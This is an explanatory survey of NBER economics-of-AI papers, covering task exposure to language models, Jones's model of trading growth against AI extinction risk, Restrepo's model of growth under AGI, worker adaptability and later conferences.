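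The title of *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), means that generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. To test whether the models could affect most of the economy, the researchers scored the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, a US database of what people do in about 1,000 occupations. They counted a task as exposed if the technology could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. GPT-4 and people who had reviewed OpenAI's models rated the tasks separately.

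| Rating | Meaning | Share of interpreters' and translators' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A language model alone could halve the time | 76.5% |
| E2 | Halving the time would need extra software built on the model | 11.8% |
| E0 | Neither would halve the time | 11.8% |

The three measures of exposure combine the shares of tasks rated E1 and E2:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

For interpreters and translators, the human ratings give an α of 76.5 percent and a β of 82.4 percent. The difference of 5.9 points is half of E2, so E2 is the 11.8 percent shown in the table. Adding that to α gives a ζ of about 88 percent. These shares match an occupation with 17 equally important tasks, with 13 of them rated E1, two E2 and two E0.

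Eloundou and colleagues estimated, using β, that 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how one counts tasks that need software not yet built. It falls to 3 percent with α and rises to 49 percent with ζ. The phrase "at least half exposed" is also loose, because β counts an E2 task as half a task, so an occupation where every task needed extra software would score exactly 50 percent.

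The human raters and GPT-4 both judged that about 15 percent of tasks were E1, but they often disagreed about which ones. They gave the same answer for 81 percent of tasks, compared with the roughly 75 percent expected if each had picked 15 percent of tasks at random. The reported correlation of 0.22 implies that GPT-4 chose only about a third of the tasks that people chose. The two sets of ratings were much closer for whole occupations, especially once the researchers included extra software. Both showed more exposure in better-paid jobs, while jobs such as dishwashing and stonemasonry had no exposed tasks.

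Exposure measures whether a tool could save time. It does not predict job losses, because a worker who saves time may become more valuable or may become unnecessary. The researchers did not predict when companies would adopt the tools, and the raters mostly judged occupations they had never worked in. Measured effects can also differ greatly from exposure ratings. The instructions to raters list software that suggests live replies to support agents as an example of E2, the category for software that could halve the time a task takes. In the customer-support study, such a tool made chats 8.5 percent shorter, though it ran on GPT-3, which was weaker than the models the raters had in mind.

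*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), another NBER working paper from outside this conference, examines the separate question of what people actually do with the technology. Even a perfect exposure score would depend on treating a job as a list of tasks. Timothy Bresnahan, who had criticized this task-based approach in 2019, was the discussant for Eloundou and colleagues' paper. Eloundou and colleagues accept that most of their analysis is invalid if the approach does not represent how people work.

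### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

The first paper of the day was *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), prompted by recent progress in generative AI. Some AI researchers warn that a system more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, could cause human extinction. Jones asked how much of this risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In his first model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g but carries a risk δ of ending humanity. After T years,

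consumption = today's consumption × e^(g × T)

chance of survival = e^(−δ × T)

It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss from running the AI a little longer, and the right side is the gain. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people become richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra consumption. Eventually the risk is no longer worth taking.

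How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a limit no matter how much people consume. With growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent annual risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. In the table, c is consumption relative to today's.

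| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life, v | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption when v reaches 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start, whatever γ is. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk. The model also implies that people who agree on the risk will still disagree about whether to take it, since poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble.

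In a second model, society faces the whole risk when it adopts the AI. If γ is 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of extinction of up to 4.9 percent. Immediate infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. But if the AI brings 10 percent growth and also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

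Longer lives matter so much because they add years, and an extra year does not lose its value as people become richer in the way that extra consumption does. A rough calculation gives most of the effect. If well-being each year stays the same, the future is worth

one year's well-being ÷ (discount rate + death rate)

If the discount rate (net of births) and the death rate are both 1 percent, the future is worth 50 times a year's well-being. With the lower death rate, it is worth about 67 times. A 25 percent chance of losing that future reduces its expected value to 50, so society breaks even at a 25 percent risk before counting any extra consumption.

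The comparison behind this result favors the AI. Jones assumes that the death rate halves as soon as society adopts the AI and never falls without it. If ordinary medicine would also lengthen lives, less of the gain would come from the AI and the acceptable risk would be lower. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse. His models also leave out spending on safety, and he points out that it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk is lower. Jones published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

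## Regulation, transformative AI and China, 2024 to 2026

The conference met in Toronto again on September 19 and 20, 2024. NBER's program lists seven papers, mostly about politics, regulation and the design of algorithms. No title mentioned generative AI or language models, though ChatGPT had been out for almost two years. Some of the papers may still have discussed them.

Two full papers were about regulation, a subject that had been given an hour in 2019. Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess presented "Unpacking the Black Box", on regulating algorithms' decisions, and Steven Callander and Hongyi Li presented "Regulating an Innovative Industry". Two more papers linked AI or automation to politics, one on workers' political preferences and the other on nation building. The rest were about online advertising, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in algorithms, and innovation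 when ownership of a new productive input is disputed.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had an hour-long session on power in the age of AI. His discussants were Daniel Gross, whose 2022 presentation covered the history of telephone operators, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, opened the second day with a keynote on AI, the economy and central banking.

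### The Stanford workshop on transformative AI

Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson organized the Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, held at Stanford University on September 18 and 19, 2025. Transformative AI did not yet exist at the time. NBER lists the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as the workshop's supporters. Each paper had 50 minutes, including 20 for questions.

Transformative AI usually means AI able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but the organizers described it by its abilities. They borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. It refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in almost every kind of thinking and work 10 to 100 times faster. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative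 AI"*, Brynjolfsson asked the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume the technology exists and work out what it would mean for their own fields. The papers therefore contain little about whether or when it will arrive. The 2017 meeting had begun with a similar thought experiment, set in 1995.

That same month, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, named nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Four are familiar subjects in economics: growth, innovation, income distribution and information flows. The other five are AI's safety risks, its effect on human well-being, who holds decision-making power, economic power between countries (geoeconomics), and how an economy moves from its present state to the new one (transition dynamics).

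The workshop papers became the 16 chapters of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a University of Chicago Press volume. Several chapters use a formal model to study one of the challenges. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show how workers in a country that imports AI could lose their jobs, and how a foreign monopolist could then charge the country high prices for the AI that replaced them. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet argue that if AI passes on information perfectly, people have less reason to produce any. Charles Jones follows his 2023 paper on extinction risk by asking how much a society should spend to reduce that risk.

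### Growth without workers

Pascual Restrepo's chapter, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), extends the task-based model he presented to the conference in 2018. In the earlier model, new tasks for people could restore labor's share of income. Restrepo now asks what happens if machines can do every task, including any new ones. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute, meaning computing power. For any kind of work,

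work done = human labor + compute used ÷ α

where α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the work at all. AGI makes every α finite, but some may remain so high that automation is not worthwhile. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines need as part of compute.

He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so output cannot keep rising unless the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and the price of that work need not soar. Restrepo suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

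If compute keeps growing, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose machines produced energy while only people did science. Energy would keep getting more plentiful while the amount of science stayed fixed, so an extra unit of science would keep getting more valuable. Eventually, compute would add more value in science than in energy, even if machines were inefficient at science.

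Once machines do some of every kind of work, they also determine what human work is worth. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skills,

output = A × (Q + C × H)

wage = A × C

labor's share of income = C × H ÷ (Q + C × H)

Here Q is total compute, H is the number of workers and A is the output from one unit of compute. C is the compute needed to replace a worker in the most compute-intensive work that worker can do. A person who works saves C units of compute, which can produce A × C elsewhere. In a competitive market, an employer will pay the worker this amount.

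In an invented example, there are 100 workers, replacing each one takes 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 of output.

| Total compute | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $10 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $10,000 | $10 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $100,000 | $10 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold while the wage stays the same, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of compute. People may keep doing supplementary work permanently, but their pay cannot stay above the cost of the compute that could replace them, because firms would automate the work. Restrepo's title comes from the same result. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed."

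Labor's share reaches zero only in the very long run. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the computers in the world and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain has, and the world's compute doubled every year, computers would match the capacity of all those brains in about 16 to 23 years. The formula would put labor's share at half only at that point. AGI might need far less compute than a brain, or far more, so this is a guide to the scale of the change rather than a forecast.

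Restrepo also extends the model to scientific research. Ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances, at a rate he calls β. If machines can do all scientific work,

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent a year, compared with 20 percent if AI did no research. Growth does not explode, because that would require compute itself to explode.

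### Whether workers would gain

Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AGI, even if workers' share of income falls. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. In an efficient economy, moving them there cannot raise output, so they must already be producing at least as much where they are. Since competitive firms pay workers what they add to output, total wages must be at least as high as before.

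The argument applies to workers as a group, and some individuals would lose. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually, which gives workers time to move to other tasks. Automation comes suddenly if compute is plentiful and firms lack only the algorithms. A worker with one task left that machines can't do may earn a large premium for it, but once an algorithm can do that task too, pay falls to the cost of the compute needed to do it.

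Restrepo's argument also depends on comparing AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. In *Discussion*, a commentary in the same volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it is unclear whether workers would gain in going from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how the economy divides income, so that workers would no longer receive what they contribute. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, since a zone without AI would have to compete for them. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, but that is an additional assumption.

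This makes the claim about wages the weakest of his main results. The claim about growth is stronger, and Thompson and colleagues show that it holds under a weaker assumption than his. For output to grow without limit, AI has to be capable of enough human work, but not all of it. They give sport as an example of work that compute could hardly replace, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo argues that in such cases enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and he imagines a tireless AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world. His argument is more convincing for therapy than for sport, but the economy could grow even if the number of athletes didn't.

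*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps Restrepo's framework but assumes that at least one essential physical task can never be automated. People would then keep that task however much compute there was. By Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work, either growth would stop or the value of their work would rise without limit, which is the opposite of his result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as checking AI's work. It argues that using unchecked AI would damage the economy and that humans "will indeed be missed." In Restrepo's model, machines learn to do this checking too, so the disagreement is about whether AI can reliably check AI.

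According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, Benjamin Jones argues in another chapter of the volume that physical experiments, regulatory approval and the time people take to adopt new products would all hold back innovation even if AI were unlimited.

The supply of compute may also fall short. Restrepo assumes that it grows without limit and does not model who pays for it. Thompson and colleagues cite data showing that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Those figures are for general-purpose processors, and the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can also substitute for hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress in language models was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. But if both slowed, the only way to get more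 compute would be to spend more, and people might remain cheaper for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that human labor would remain cost-effective for decades in some of them, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Which workers could cope with losing their jobs

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could change, but they don't measure how well workers would manage after losing their jobs. In their workshop paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre therefore built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 96 percent of US workers.

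The index has four parts: savings that workers can easily draw on, how well their skills fit other jobs, the density of employment where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers an occupation's score. Earlier research links each of these to how much losing a job harms workers. The researchers measured how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average on each part, averaged the four numbers, and ranked the results from 0 to 100 percent. An occupation at 75 percent has a higher capacity than the occupations of three-quarters of US workers.

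They measured exposure to language models using β from *GPTs are GPTs*. The table shows some of the occupations in the most exposed quarter.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% | 53,000 |
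| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

Exposure and capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with capacity above the median worker's. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. They work mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, and their share of employment is highest in college towns and state capitals. The introduction to the volume gives 7.2 million for this group, probably from an earlier draft.

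The finding is useful because people often take high exposure to mean high risk. But much of the correlation comes from savings, which have the strongest correlation with exposure of the four parts, at 0.59. The correlation for how well workers' skills fit other jobs is only 0.23. Savings help people get through a period without work and search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre report limited evidence that this leads to better-paid jobs.

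Another weakness of the skills measure is that it gives more weight to similar occupations that are large or expected to grow, without considering whether AI could do them too. A web developer's skills may fit many other computing jobs, but those jobs are often highly exposed to AI as well. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge more broadly that if transformative AI made whole skills redundant in many occupations, skills that transfer well today might not help. Their index is therefore better suited to a limited wave of layoffs than to the economy that the workshop asked its authors to imagine.

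### A public statement and a conference on China

NBER guidelines kept policy recommendations out of the workshop volume. On July 13, 2026, its three editors released a public statement calling for new policies and institutions. They wrote it with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, an organization that tests AI systems. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories disagreed about how large AI's effects would be. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*, notes that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to do little for productivity soon, while Charles Jones thinks it could greatly speed up growth.

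The conference's four regular organizers planned to return the conference to Toronto on September 23 and 24, 2026. NBER's call for papers focused on how China creates, uses and regulates AI, and on comparisons with the rest of the world. Suggested topics included trade, national security, privacy, and differences in how quickly countries adopt AI. The organizers invited both finished studies and overviews that set out a research agenda.

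The call describes the meeting as the tenth annual conference. The 2019 conference was the third, so the ninth must have been in 2025. NBER is probably counting the Stanford workshop, which took place in the conference's usual month but had a different name and only one of the four regular organizers.

The conference had already covered Chinese AI in 2020, when Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman presented a study of Chinese facial recognition companies that work for public security agencies. A contract with an agency can give a company access to government surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. The economists compared contracts with agencies that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with agencies that had few. Companies developed more commercial software after the contracts that offered more data. Because both groups had won government work, the comparison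 helps separate the value of the data from that of public money and official connections.
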